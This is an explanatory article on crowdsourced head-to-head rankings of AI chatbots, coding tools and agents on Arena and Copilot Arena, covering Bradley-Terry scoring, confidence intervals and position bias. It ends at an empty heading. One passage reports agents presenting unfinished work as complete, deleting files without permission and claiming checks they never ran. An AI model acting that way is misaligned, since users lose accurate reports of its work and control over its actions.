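# Crowdsourced head-to-head comparison of AI coding tools and agents

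## How anonymous head-to-head comparison works and how it spread from chat to agents

Crowdsourced head-to-head comparison ranks AI systems by users' votes. A person types a request, two AI systems answer it anonymously, and the person votes for the better answer. An arena platform is a public site or tool that collects these votes and turns them into a ranking. The largest, Arena (arena.ai), began in 2023 at the University of California, Berkeley, and at first compared only chatbots. Its rankings now also cover web apps, images, video and agents. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or a file system.

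### One battle from start to finish

Someone who wants a small web page that splits a restaurant bill among friends can open Arena in battle mode and type the request. The platform sends it to two randomly chosen models and shows the results side by side. The user votes for one, though some platforms also accept a tie or "both bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. Each such comparison is usually called a battle.

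If she asks for a change before voting, the same two models respond. After she votes, the platform draws a new pair for the next response, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). A vote can therefore be based on one turn of conversation or several, and one chat can contain several battles. Arena uses the votes to compute the models' scores and, according to its *How It Works*, shares some of the feedback with model developers.

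Some votes come from users who did not set out to compare models. Since March 2026 Arena has converted 10% of its direct chats, in which a user talks to one model, into battles between two randomly drawn models. Arena first used these votes in its rankings on 12 May, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. These battles start in the middle of a conversation, and their requests tend to be longer, harder and more often about coding.

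### Why the names are hidden, and why people compare

A voter who knows that one answer comes from a famous developer may vote based on the developer's reputation. Arena's *FAQ* says models are anonymous to keep voting fair and remove bias. Arena therefore does not count votes cast after the names appear, or votes in the separate mode where users pick both models themselves. Even without the names, a regular user may still recognise a model by its tone or layout.

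Asking users to compare two answers avoids much of the inconsistency that comes from asking them to grade a single answer from 1 to 10. One person's 7 is another's 9, and the same person may grade more harshly after seeing several excellent answers. A strict voter and a lenient one can still agree on which of two pages is better, even if they disagree about how good it is. Both models also receive the same request, so a model does not fall in the rankings merely because its request was hard.

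A vote for the left page doesn't record how much better the voter found it, or whether either page computes the bill correctly. A model could win every battle and still fail at most of what people ask, as long as its opponents did worse. A "both bad" button recovers a little of this missing information.

The main alternative to voting is a static benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, such as programming exercises with automatic tests. Static benchmarks are easy to repeat and have right answers. But once the questions are public, they can end up in the training data of later models, a problem known as contamination. Multiple-choice questions are also unlike most of what people ask a chatbot to do. *Computer Agent Arena*, a paper on agents that operate a computer, similarly describes hand-made benchmarks for such agents as narrow, prone to contamination and far from real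 use.

Users' own requests keep changing and follow what people want. But nobody has written an answer key for the bill-splitting page, so the voter's opinion has to serve as one. The mix of requests also depends on who happens to visit. Arena claims that its users generate signals of real-world usefulness that no static benchmark can capture on its own. Arena sells evaluations, so it has an interest in this claim. The claim may well be true, but it does not follow that a vote is a good measure of usefulness.

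### Agents, harnesses and the data they leave

A chatbot can write the bill-splitting page in one go. An agent writes a first version, runs it, reads the error message, corrects the file and tries again. The model chooses these steps but can only produce text by itself, so the software around it, called the harness, supplies the tools, the standing instructions and the loop that feeds each result back to the model.

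A harness can override the user's request. In *WebDev Arena*, the software developer Simon Willison described trying Arena's site for comparing web apps. He began his request with "No React, just HTML + CSS + JavaScript" (React is a popular library for building web interfaces), but both models built React apps. He got the models to display the site's standing instructions, which specified React.

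In September 2026 Arena reported on 21 combinations of coding model and harness and found that the harness could also change the cost significantly, even where success rates were similar. An agent's rank therefore reflects both its model and its harness. Some entries name both. For example, "gpt-5.6-sol-xhigh (codex-harness)", which Arena added to a coding leaderboard in July 2026, is an OpenAI model running in the harness of OpenAI's own coding tool.

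The trace is the full record of the messages, tool calls, results and errors in an agent's session. For the bill-splitting page, it would include each failed attempt as well as the version that worked. Preference data show which of two outputs a person preferred for the same request. A developer can use many such records to train a reward model, which predicts which output people would prefer. Arena has trained reward models on its own votes. Since July 2026, according to its announcement at the time, it has used reward models to rate systems while human votes accumulate.

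### From Chatbot Arena to Agent Mode

Chatbot Arena began at Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab as a project of LMSYS, a research collective. The encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)* gives its release date as 24 April 2023. In September 2024 the platform moved to its own site, lmarena.ai. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) described the move as a graduation from the collective. In 2025 the researchers formed a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., and ran it under the brand LMArena, McKay reported in *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. The company renamed itself Arena on 28 January 2026.

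While the name changed, the method spread to other kinds of output:

- 2023: Chatbot Arena asks users to choose between two chatbot replies.
- November 2024: Copilot Arena offers programmers two completions of the code they are writing, inside their editor.
- December 2024: WebDev Arena shows two generated web apps side by side.
- 2025: Computer Agent Arena compares agents that operate cloud-hosted computers.
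- October 2025: BrowserArena compares agents that carry out users' tasks on live websites.
- October 2025: BigCodeArena runs the code that two models write, so that users can judge the result as well as the text.
- November 2025: Code Arena has models build web apps step by step with tools, and users vote on the finished apps.
- June 2026: Agent Mode gives users an agent for longer work, and its leaderboard ranks models from single sessions, without paired votes.

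On 29 June 2026, Arena reported totals of more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations. It also reported over 10 million monthly users, up from the 5 million it had claimed in January. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, though many conversations take place in modes without voting. The chat ranking alone was based on 9,241,799 votes over 427 models on 22 November, according to Arena (2026).

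Agent sessions accumulate faster because they can enter the ranking without a vote. By 13 August, ten weeks after the agent leaderboard opened, Arena (2026) had counted 1,793,983 sessions across 49 models.

### What changes when people judge work instead of text

A voter can read two paragraphs and choose within a minute, but comparing two apps requires opening and using them. WebDev Arena therefore runs both apps in sandboxes, sealed-off environments that keep a faulty program from doing damage elsewhere, and displays them in two frames on one page. Code Arena also logs every action and lets users inspect the whole project, according to InfoQ's *Code Arena Launches as a New Benchmark for Real-World AI Coding Performance*. Voters still have to find the faults themselves, and someone who tests a bill-splitting page only with equal shares will miss a bug that appears only when one guest pays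 nothing.

A paired vote on agents also requires two runs, and the user must wait for the slower one. She will usually keep only one of the results. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), a ranking of agents on coding work, the median task on 22 November took 4.8 minutes with Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its High setting and an hour with Claude Fable 5.2 at Max, the top entry. The median cost per task for Fable 5.2 at Max was $33.11.

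Long tasks also make it harder to keep both agents working on the same request. Arena (2026) found that most Agent Mode users hand over a whole job in their first message, then take back some control after seeing the first response. Suppose one agent builds the wrong page and the other builds a good page with the wrong currency. Once the user has corrected each one, the agents are no longer doing the same task, and a vote between their final pages partly reflects the user's own instructions.

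An agent's actions can have side effects outside the chat, which a chatbot's text cannot have by itself. Since August 2026 users have been able to connect Agent Mode to GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and let the agent push changes to their projects. In October Arena added connections to Gmail, Google Drive and Calendar that let the agent act as well as read, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*.

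For a fair battle, both agents must start from the same state and not interfere with each other. A platform can give each agent its own copy of a cloud-hosted computer, but both agents would still contact the same real people, and if both answer the same email, the comparison is spoiled.

Voters don't see most of an agent's work. In one week that Arena analysed, Agent Mode sessions averaged about 16.5 tool calls, and coding sessions produced roughly 1,000 lines of code each. Few users will read all that. They look at the result and at the agent's own account of it, which can be false. In the same analysis, some agents left part of a job undone and presented it as complete, although they could have disclosed the gap. Arena calls this bluffing and says it is rarer than ordinary incomplete work but more consequential.

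A later comparison of 27 models across 90,000 sessions showed similar failures. Arena reported in October 2026 that even leading models sometimes delete files without permission or claim checks they never performed. A voter who sees a tidy page and a confident summary is unlikely to notice either problem.

Arena dropped the paired vote for its agent leaderboard. Each session has one agent, and the ranking draws on behaviours measured in the session, called signals, such as whether the user confirmed that the task was done. Arena still uses pairs where a person can judge the output at a glance. Since 21 October 2026, Agent Mode has shown users two images for some requests and asked them to choose one.

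The shift from comparing chat replies to comparing agents' work leaves three questions open. Do the votes measure whether the work is correct, or whether it pleases someone who has seen only part of it? Can a developer rise in the rankings without building a better system? And can the votes be used to train models to do better work, or will models trained on them learn mainly to look good to voters?

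## From votes to a ranking

As of 19 June 2026, Arena's WebDev leaderboard, which ranks models by the web apps they generate, had reduced 391,241 votes to one score for each of 90 models. Anthropic's claude-fable-5 scored 1654 and Z.ai's glm-5.2 (max) scored 1593 (Arena, 2026). The 61-point difference predicts how often voters would choose the first model's app over the second's.

### What a score means

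The prediction comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The platform's early paper *Chatbot Arena* (2024) adopted it for AI systems. The model gives each system a single score, s. On Arena's scale, the probability that system A beats system B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((sB − sA)/400))

For the two models above, the exponent is (1593 − 1654)/400, or about −0.15. Ten to that power is about 0.70, so claude-fable-5 should win about 1/1.70, or 59%, of its battles against glm-5.2. The predicted win rate is 64% for a 100-point lead, 76% for a 200-point lead, and 91% for a 400-point lead.

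The first-place model can therefore be expected to win only a small majority of its battles against the runner-up. In a September 2026 copy of the same Arena leaderboard, an OpenAI model led with 1796 points and an Anthropic model followed with 1764. Under the formula, that gap means the leader should win 55% of the battles between the two.

Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 500 points to every model's score would not change them. Whoever runs the ranking therefore has to choose a reference point. Chatbot Arena set one older model, Mixtral-8x7b-instruct-v0.1, at 1,114 points (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*).

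Some descriptions of the scale are misleading. In a post on extensions of the model, Arena writes the win probability with the natural exponential function and then multiplies the fitted coefficients by 400. Taken literally, that would mean a 61-point lead wins only 54% of battles. But Arena's published confidence intervals are less than half as wide as that reading implies, and they fit the base-10 formula well.

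### Fitting all the battles at once

Arena discards some votes before computing a ranking. If thousands of people paste in the same prompt, it keeps only a limited number of those battles. In July 2025 Arena reported that this step removed around 10% of submitted votes. Arena also removes conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its name, which accounted for less than 4% of votes.

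A program then looks for the set of scores that makes the remaining votes most probable. For any trial set of scores, the formula gives a probability for the outcome of each battle. The program adjusts all the scores together until the product of those probabilities is as large as possible. The scores of two models that were never paired can still be compared, because both were paired with other models.

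People often call the results Elo ratings, after the system used in chess. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) also describes the platform's method as Elo. Elo uses the same curve to turn a difference in ratings into a win probability, but it updates the ratings after each game and doesn't use that game again. With an update size of 10, beating glm-5.2 would raise claude-fable-5's rating by 10 × (1 − 0.59), or about 4 points, and losing would lower it by about 6. The same results in a different order would produce different final ratings.

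That suits chess players, who improve and decline. A model with fixed weights does neither, so a vote from March should count as much as one from May. Arena points out that scores updated battle by battle never converge, although they adapt when conditions change. Scores fitted to all the battles together stabilize as votes accumulate, but they still count old votes even if the service behind a model's name has changed. Arena can remove such votes by hand. In July 2026 it recalculated claude-fable-5's score on several leaderboards, including the one for code, from votes cast since 1 July, so the score of 1654 in the example is out of date.

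The basic formula allows only a win or a loss, so ties need a workaround. According to Huang and colleagues, Chatbot Arena counts every decisive vote as two identical results and every tie as one win and one loss. A tie therefore gives each side half a win, which is less than the favourite was expected to get. A favourite with a 61-point lead is expected to get 0.59 of a win, and one with a 400-point lead is expected to get 0.91, so a tie counts more heavily against the stronger favourite.

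A ranking can count a tie as half a win for each side. If a platform also records "both bad" votes as ties, two useless pages affect the scores in the same way as two excellent ones that tie. Another option is to drop ties and fit only the decisive votes. Some statistical models instead give a tie its own probability, for example by assuming that voters declare a draw when the difference they perceive is below some threshold.

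### How many votes a score needs

If two systems are evenly matched, each battle is like a coin toss. After n battles the standard error of a system's win rate is 0.5/√n. Near 50%, one percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 points of score, so the standard error of the score is about 347/√n. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side:

half-width ≈ 1.96 × 347/√n ≈ 680/√n points

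Each vote compares two systems, so the average number of battles per system is twice the number of votes divided by the number of systems. Computer Agent Arena collected 2,201 votes on 12 agents, or about 367 battles per agent, which gives a half-width of about 36 points. Copilot Arena collected 11,604 votes on 10 models, or about 2,321 battles per model, which gives a half-width of about 14 points.

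The uncertainty in the difference between two such scores is about 1.4 times the uncertainty in either score alone. Two agents on Computer Agent Arena would have to be roughly 50 points apart, which corresponds to a win rate of 57%, for the votes to clearly separate them. On Copilot Arena, about 20 points, or 53%, would be enough.

Published intervals are close to what the formula gives. On 29 December 2025 the top entry on LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2025), an Anthropic model, had 4,564 votes and an interval of plus or minus 11 points, where the formula gives 10. Intervals narrow as votes come in, and halving one takes four times as many votes. The leading entry's interval fell from plus or minus 13 points on 3,592 votes in the 16 December edition to plus or minus 10 points on 6,197 votes in the 12 January 2026 edition.

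The match is not always so good. A Google model on the December leaderboard had 9,824 votes and an interval of plus or minus 9, although the formula gives 7. One likely reason is that in July 2025 Arena began giving less weight to common kinds of battles. Unequally weighted votes contain less information than the same number of equally weighted ones, and Arena said at the time that its intervals had become wider. Lopsided battles also provide less information than even ones, and the opponents' scores are estimates, which adds uncertainty.

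All these intervals assume that each vote is an independent draw from the same population of users and requests, and that each system has one fixed strength. Huang and colleagues observe that the same people, or people of the same type, may judge many prompts. A hundred votes from one person then count as a hundred separate opinions, and the true uncertainty is larger than the published figure. The intervals also do not account for a bias that all voters share. If everyone prefers the prettier page, more votes narrow the interval but do not remove the effect of that preference on the score.

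Scores can move quickly while a model is new. The model minimax-m3 had 1528 points on 5 June 2026, according to Arena (2026), and 1505 two weeks later. Four other models in both lists moved by 7 points or less. The drop may reflect early luck, new opponents or a different mix of requests, but the scores alone are not enough to tell these causes apart.

### Raw rank and rank spread

A leaderboard that numbers its entries 1, 2, 3 suggests an order that the votes may not support. Until November 2025, Arena dealt with this by letting models share a rank when their intervals overlapped. Since then, Arena has shown two figures. The raw rank is simply the model's position by score, with no ties. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst rank that the confidence intervals allow:

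- Best rank: 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval.
- Worst rank: 1 plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval.

In the September 2026 table, the leader has a score of 1796 ± 19, a range of 1777 to 1815. The runner-up has a score of 1764 ± 15, a range of 1749 to 1779. These intervals overlap by two points, so both models have a rank spread of 1 to 2. A model with only 228 votes has a score of 1449 ± 42, a raw rank of 56, and a rank spread of 44 to 74.

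Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. This rule is cautious, because two 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the scores is clear. If the errors in the top two scores are roughly independent, the uncertainty in their difference is the square root of 19² + 15², or about 24 points. The scores differ by 32 points, so the September votes favour the leader, though its true advantage could be from about 8 to 56 points, which corresponds to winning 51% to 58% of battles against the runner-up.

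Overlap between confidence intervals is a sensible warning when readers compare many models at once. With 127 models in the table, about six of the 95% intervals should miss the true score by chance.

### Who meets whom, and the code that computes the scores

Arena draws the models for each battle at random, but the odds are not completely even. Under the rules in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, at least one model in every battle must be publicly available, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. Each public model typically has the same chance of selection, "with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". Copilot Arena, by contrast, took the models' speed into account when it chose pairs.

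An uneven schedule can bias the scores as well as affect their precision. A model may do better against some opponents than its score predicts, and meeting those opponents more often would raise its score. Arena therefore weights each battle in inverse proportion to how often that pair of models is matched. It claims that this keeps the scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities it uses. The weights can correct for uneven pairings, but not for models facing requests from different periods, as when one left the platform a year ago and another joined last month.

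The same policy requires at least 1,000 votes before a public model goes on the leaderboard. Seven of the 127 models in the September WebDev table had fewer, including the one with 228.

Anyone can inspect the calculation. In December 2025 LMArena released Arena-Rank, the Python package behind its leaderboards, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows free reuse. The package fits the Bradley-Terry model, applies the weights and computes the confidence intervals with a formula. LMArena previously used bootstrapping, which meant drawing many random samples from the votes and refitting the scores each time. It found that the two methods gave nearly the same intervals. The new method and other improvements make the code more than 30 times as fast as before.

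An example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank* documentation ranks models using a public dataset of about 140,000 battles. Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first with 1124 points and an interval from 1118 to 1131. An earlier preview of the same model is second with 1098, but its interval, from 1082 to 1114, overlaps with those of several models below it. These scores can't be compared directly with the live scores because the example uses a different zero point.

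Arena says outsiders can audit the leaderboard with the data it has released. They can check the method, but they can't recompute today's ranking from scratch, because Arena releases only a fraction of its votes and filters them in a separate pipeline before the package processes them.

### Extra terms for known biases

The Bradley-Terry formula is easy to extend, and Arena gives this as one of its reasons for using it. Suppose that voters favour whichever app appears on the left by 14 points. Two equal models would split the votes 52 to 48 in favour of the left side. If the fit includes a term for position, it can attribute the extra votes to position and leave the two models level. The program estimates this term together with the scores, from the same votes. Style control, which removes the effect of features such as length and formatting, works the same way.

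Arena needed two such terms in May 2026, when it began to count votes from the 10% of direct chats that it converts into battles. It found two biases in these votes that it had not seen before. One favoured the model on the left, and the other favoured a model from the same organisation as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation.

The bias towards the left should largely cancel out in the ranking if each model appears on both sides equally often. The advantage for models from the same organisation as the direct-chat model doesn't cancel, because users choose which model to chat with. Developers whose models are already popular would enter more battles with the advantage, so their popularity would raise their scores.

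Arena added a term for each bias to the fit for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards, but not for WebDev. It did not say how large either bias was. Arena said it would gradually add the votes collected from March to May over the following month, and that scores might shift slightly as a result. It does not use these battles if the voter skips the choice, so skipped ones do not enter the fit as ties.

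An extra term corrects only for effects that someone has thought to measure, and it assumes that each effect is about the same for every model. Someone also has to decide what counts as bias. A model from the same developer may better match the earlier conversation's tone and way of organising code, so a user who wants consistency has a reason to prefer its reply. Arena removes this advantage from its scores, which is reasonable for a general ranking but less so for a user deciding whether to change models halfway through a project.

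### Removing a handful of votes

To test how much a ranking depends on individual votes, Huang and colleagues looked for the fewest votes they could delete to change which model came first. Because trying every combination would take far too long, they estimated each vote's influence on the difference between two models' scores, deleted the most influential votes and refitted the ranking model to confirm that the order had changed. This method can miss a smaller set that would also work, so its counts are upper limits on the number needed.

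Deleting just two votes from a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first. Both votes were defeats by much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such defeats have a large effect because the formula gives them a very low probability. When a model is expected to win 95% of the time, a loss pulls its score down almost twice as hard as a loss in an even match.

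For WebDev Arena, the number was 18 of 10,501 votes, or 0.17%. Huang and colleagues also repeated the test on rankings in which models with overlapping intervals share a place. In those rankings, they counted a change when a model joined or left the group in first place.

| Source of votes | Votes | Deleted to change the top score | Deleted to change the group in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
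| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

MT-bench, the most robust of these, has 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. It also compares only six models, so the leader may simply have had a larger lead over the next model.

These numbers describe the worst case. When Huang and colleagues deleted 1% of the votes at random, the leader stayed first in all 100 trials for WebDev Arena and in 77 for Chatbot Arena. The problem also occurs outside AI. Deleting 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team in a ranking based on their results. The confidence intervals already give some indication of when two competitors are nearly tied.

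The deletion test adds information that the intervals don't, because the intervals assume a random sample of votes and the deleted votes were unusual. For WebDev Arena, deleting 1.5% of the votes changed even the ranking that allowed for overlapping intervals. A very large vote total doesn't make a ranking secure either, because the models at the top are often the newest and have had the least time to collect votes. The two leaders in the September 2026 WebDev table had 1,810 and 2,570 votes, while several models below them had more than 15,000. Huang and colleagues suggest making rankings sturdier by asking voters how confident they are and filtering out uninformative prompts.

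### When one score is not enough

Giving each system a single score assumes that voters' preferences fit one consistent order. If A beats B in 60% of battles and B beats C in 60%, the odds multiply, and the formula predicts that A beats C in about 69%. But voters might prefer A's design to B's, B's features to C's and C's simplicity to A's, each by 60 to 40. If each pair has the same number of battles, the best fit gives all three systems the same score and wrongly predicts an even split in every pair. More votes narrow the intervals around those scores but don't correct the predictions.

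Differences between tasks are probably the more common problem. Suppose A wins 80% of its battles against B over browser games but only 30% over business dashboards. If users request equal numbers of each, A wins 55% overall and leads by about 35 rating points. If games fall to a quarter of requests, A wins 42.5% and trails by about 53 points, although neither system has changed. The score describes performance on the mix of requests the platform received, so A can rank higher even though B is the better choice for someone who builds only dashboards.

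In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) argue that a single global ranking can systematically misrepresent users who want fundamentally different behaviour from a model. They use social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, to design leaderboards that remain stable when users differ. Collecting more votes would not solve the problem they describe, because users with minority needs would still be a minority in a larger dataset.

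Separate rankings help when the platform can distinguish between types of task. In February 2026, Arena divided its WebDev leaderboard into one category for single-file HTML pages and another for multi-file React apps. Developers can now check the ranking for the kind of work they care about, but each category has fewer votes. Splitting the votes evenly between two categories makes each confidence interval about 40% wider.

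## Voting on code completions inside the editor

Many programmers get suggestions as they type from AI tools such as GitHub Copilot, which read the open file and propose the next few lines of code. A programmer can accept a suggestion with one key. Copilot Arena showed completions from two models and counted the accepted one as the winner. Because this happened inside the editor, its requests came from code that people were already writing.

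Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Berkeley released Copilot Arena in autumn 2024 as a free extension for Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the tool's design and its first three months of votes in *Copilot Arena*, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The conference website lists the paper as *EvalX*.

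### From a pause in typing to a vote

When the user stops typing for half a second, the extension sends the code to two models. Once both respond, it shows their completions one above the other as grey preview text. Tab inserts the top completion and Shift+Tab inserts the bottom one. Either key counts as a vote for the model that wrote the inserted code, and there is no key for a tie. If the user likes neither completion and keeps typing, nothing enters the ranking.

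If the two models write identical code, the extension shows it once. If one model returns nothing, the user sees only the other's completion. Users have to turn off any other completion tool, so Copilot Arena replaces their usual assistant while they use it.

The extension always sends the current file to the platform's servers and to the companies that run the models. A privacy setting controls what the platform keeps:

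- Default: the user's code and the completions, for research.
- Debug: the user's code, only for finding faults in the extension.
- Private: no code.

The platform also logs votes, response times, file types, the lengths of the code and the completions, the position of each model and a user ID. Chi and colleagues write that it logs these under every privacy setting, but their instructions to users say that the Private setting disables all logging. Programmers whose employers forbid them to send code to outside servers can't take part under any setting, so the voters probably include few people who work on confidential software.

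### Waiting for the slower model

A pair of completions can't appear until the slower model finishes. LMArena's *Copilot Arena*, a post from November 2024, gives median response times from 0.55 seconds for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.29 seconds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Users who get these two models together will usually wait more than two seconds, and the longer users wait, the less often they accept either completion.

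Copilot Arena therefore draws fast pairs more often. Each pair of models i and j has a weight θij, and the probability of drawing that pair is:

p(i, j) = exp(θij/τ) / Σ exp(θkl/τ)

The sum runs over all pairs, of which ten models make 45. A program adjusts the weights to reduce the average wait:

L = Σ p(i, j) × (expected wait for the slower of i and j)

The program estimates expected waits from past response times, using a log-normal distribution, which allows for occasional very long delays. The temperature τ keeps it from drawing only the fastest pairs. If one pair's weight is 5 higher than another's, that pair is 148 times as likely to appear at a temperature of 1, 2.7 times as likely at 5, and 1.6 times as likely at 10. The researchers used values between 5 and 10. The median wait fell by a third, from 1.61 seconds under uniform sampling to 1.07 seconds.

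The drawback is that fast pairs supply more of the votes. The researchers' Bradley-Terry fit weights every vote equally, without the correction for uneven pairing that Arena now applies.

Showing both completions together also hides each model's speed from the voter. DeepSeek V2.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the November 2024 ranking, but they were the slowest of its nine models. In an ordinary completion tool, users would have noticed the delay. A developer choosing a completion model therefore needs response times as well as scores.

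### Teaching chat models to fill a gap

In 65% of cases there was code after the cursor as well as before it, so the model had to fill a gap. One example the researchers released contains the unfinished line `return Math.floor(Math.random()*)`, from a function meant to return a random number between `min` and `max`. The missing part could be `(max - min + 1) + min`. Some models are trained specifically to fill gaps like this, but chat models mostly learn to write from beginning to end. When told to supply only the missing part, they often repeat code already in the file or get the indentation wrong.

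The researchers solve this by letting the model write a longer snippet. They prompt it to start by repeating some of the code before the gap and to finish by repeating some of the code after it. The extension then deletes the parts of the snippet that overlap with the file. In the example, the model can write the whole `return` line, and the extension keeps only the missing part.

The researchers tested the method on 1,640 gaps made in working programs. The table gives results for a prompt that contains the code before the gap followed by the code after it. The pass rates come from Chi and colleagues. The formatting figures come from LMArena, which tested earlier versions of the two Gemini models.

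| Model | Formatting errors before | Formatting errors after | Passed tests before | Passed tests after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% | 17% | 56% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 27% | 61% | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 34% | 62% | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 66% | 42% | 43% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86% | 40% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82% | 43% | 10% | 43% |

Across nine models and four prompt layouts, the method raised the pass rate in 33 of 36 combinations. All three declines were in Gemini models. The method made chat models usable for completion, but some still made far more formatting errors than others. The researchers say they checked the collected data by hand and found no significant formatting problems.

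### Why most votes go to the top completion

Users chose the top completion in 86% of battles. The extension decides at random which model goes on top, so the advantage should largely cancel out.

Position bias shrinks the gaps between models' scores even when the order of completions is random. Suppose 72% of votes go to the top completion whatever the bottom one contains, and the other 28% come from real comparisons that favour neither position. The top completion then gets 86% of the votes. A model that wins every real comparison gets all of the 28% but only half of the 72%, because its completion is on top half the time, so it wins 64% of its battles. On the leaderboard of 29 May 2025, the highest and lowest scores were 85 points apart, which predicts that the highest-scoring model would beat the lowest 62% of the time. The models may differ in quality by more than these scores suggest.

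The researchers checked whether people were pressing Tab by reflex. Users took a median of 6 seconds to choose the top completion and 9 seconds to choose the bottom one, so most had time to read something. Those who chose the bottom completion took longer when the two were similar, as people would if they were comparing them closely. Those who chose the top one took no longer, perhaps because some of them found it good enough and did not read the other.

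Results for individual models fit that explanation. Arena found that in the early data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 86.7% of the time when its completion was on top, and Gemini 1.5 Flash won 85%. When their completions were on the bottom, Claude won 23.4% and Gemini 12.8%. Most of the difference between the two models therefore came from the minority of users who passed over the top completion.

### Comparing the ranking with tests and chat votes

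In three months Copilot Arena served more than 4.5 million suggestions from 10 models and collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users. The users worked in 103 programming languages, but 49% of the files were in Python. Of the tasks, 26% were backend work (code that runs on a server), 20% were frontend work (the interface), and 18% were algorithm design, the usual subject of coding benchmarks. The median request contained about 1,600 characters of code, and 5% of requests contained more than 18,000.

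Chi and colleagues compared their ranking with three static benchmarks, which consist mainly of Python exercises with automatic tests, and with two rankings from Chatbot Arena. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The last column of the table shows the correlations recalculated from their published ranks without the model Qwen 2.5 Coder.

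| Other ranking | Correlation with Copilot Arena | Without Qwen 2.5 Coder |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (tests) | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| LiveCodeBench (tests) | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| BigCodeBench (tests) | −0.15 | 0.13 |
| Chatbot Arena, all chats (votes) | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Chatbot Arena, coding chats (votes) | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The researchers conclude that human feedback captures aspects of performance that static benchmarks miss, but these correlations only weakly support this. Each comparison covers only eight or nine models, and with nine models a correlation must reach about 0.7 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level, which none of them does. The middle of the ranking was also nearly tied. In November 2024, five of the nine models were within 19 points of one another, and each score had a margin of roughly 15 to 20 points.

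Qwen strongly affects the comparison because it shared last place on Copilot Arena but came second, third and joint first on the static benchmarks. Without Qwen, LiveBench agrees with Copilot Arena about as well as the general chat ranking does, and only the ranking from coding chats still agrees noticeably better.

A model can be good at filling short gaps in code and still be poor at solving whole exercises. Codestral 25.01, which the French company Mistral built for coding, tied for first place on Copilot Arena. But Willison points out in *Codestral 25.01* that the model solved only 11% of the tasks on Aider Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages. Qwen 2.5 Coder solved 16%.

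### Do the tasks explain the difference?

Chi and colleagues attribute the different ranking to more realistic tasks. They compared win rates on frontend and backend work with those on algorithm design, and made similar comparisons between long and short contexts, between filling gaps and open-ended completion, and between Python and other languages. They counted a change when the win rate for a pair of models differed by more than 16.6 percentage points between the two groups.

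Task type had the largest effect, changing the results for 14 of the 45 pairs. Context length changed 8 pairs, the presence of a gap 7, and programming language 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better against four opponents on frontend and backend work than on algorithms, while Llama 3.1 405B did worse against four.

Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because the groups are small. If the votes were spread evenly, each pair would have about 258, with roughly 46 on algorithm design. Random variation alone would then produce changes in two or three pairs for task type, about four for context length, and less than one for programming language, where both groups are large. The effect of task type is too large to dismiss, but the effect of context length is uncertain.

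This supports part of the researchers' explanation. Models do have different strengths on different tasks, and most of Copilot Arena's tasks are not algorithm exercises. Programming language is unlikely to explain the disagreement with Python benchmarks, since it hardly affected the win rates. A more direct test would rank the models using only the algorithm votes and see if the result is closer to the benchmarks. But with only about 2,090 such votes, each score would have a margin of error of roughly 33 points, too wide to separate most of these models.

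Formatting may explain another part of the disagreement, though the researchers suggest that small models such as Qwen have had too much exposure to benchmark-style problems. LMArena's *Copilot Arena* leaderboard of May 2025 contains two versions of Qwen 2.5 Coder, which faced the same kinds of task. The one that used its built-in method for filling gaps scored 998 and shared first place, while the chat version, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, scored 950 and shared last place. The two may differ in other ways, but the 48-point difference suggests that the chat version's low rank had much to do with how it filled gaps.

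The formatting errors in the earlier table also suggest that formatting influenced the votes. The six chat models, ordered from fewest remaining errors to most, are Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, which is also their order in the November 2024 ranking. This doesn't prove that formatting decided the votes, because the match is looser for the other two prompt layouts that LMArena tested, and a generally better model may both format code more reliably and write better code.

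Chi and colleagues argue that formatting was not decisive. They tested DeepSeek's model with both its built-in method and the snippet method, and it scored almost the same with each. But DeepSeek withdrew the model before they had many votes, and the resulting interval is wide enough to allow a loss of around 44 points, nearly as large as the gap between the two Qwen versions.

The different tasks probably explain some of the disagreement with the benchmarks, but the data can't separate their effect from that of formatting, or from the difference between passing a test and satisfying a programmer.

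### Vote, acceptance and survival

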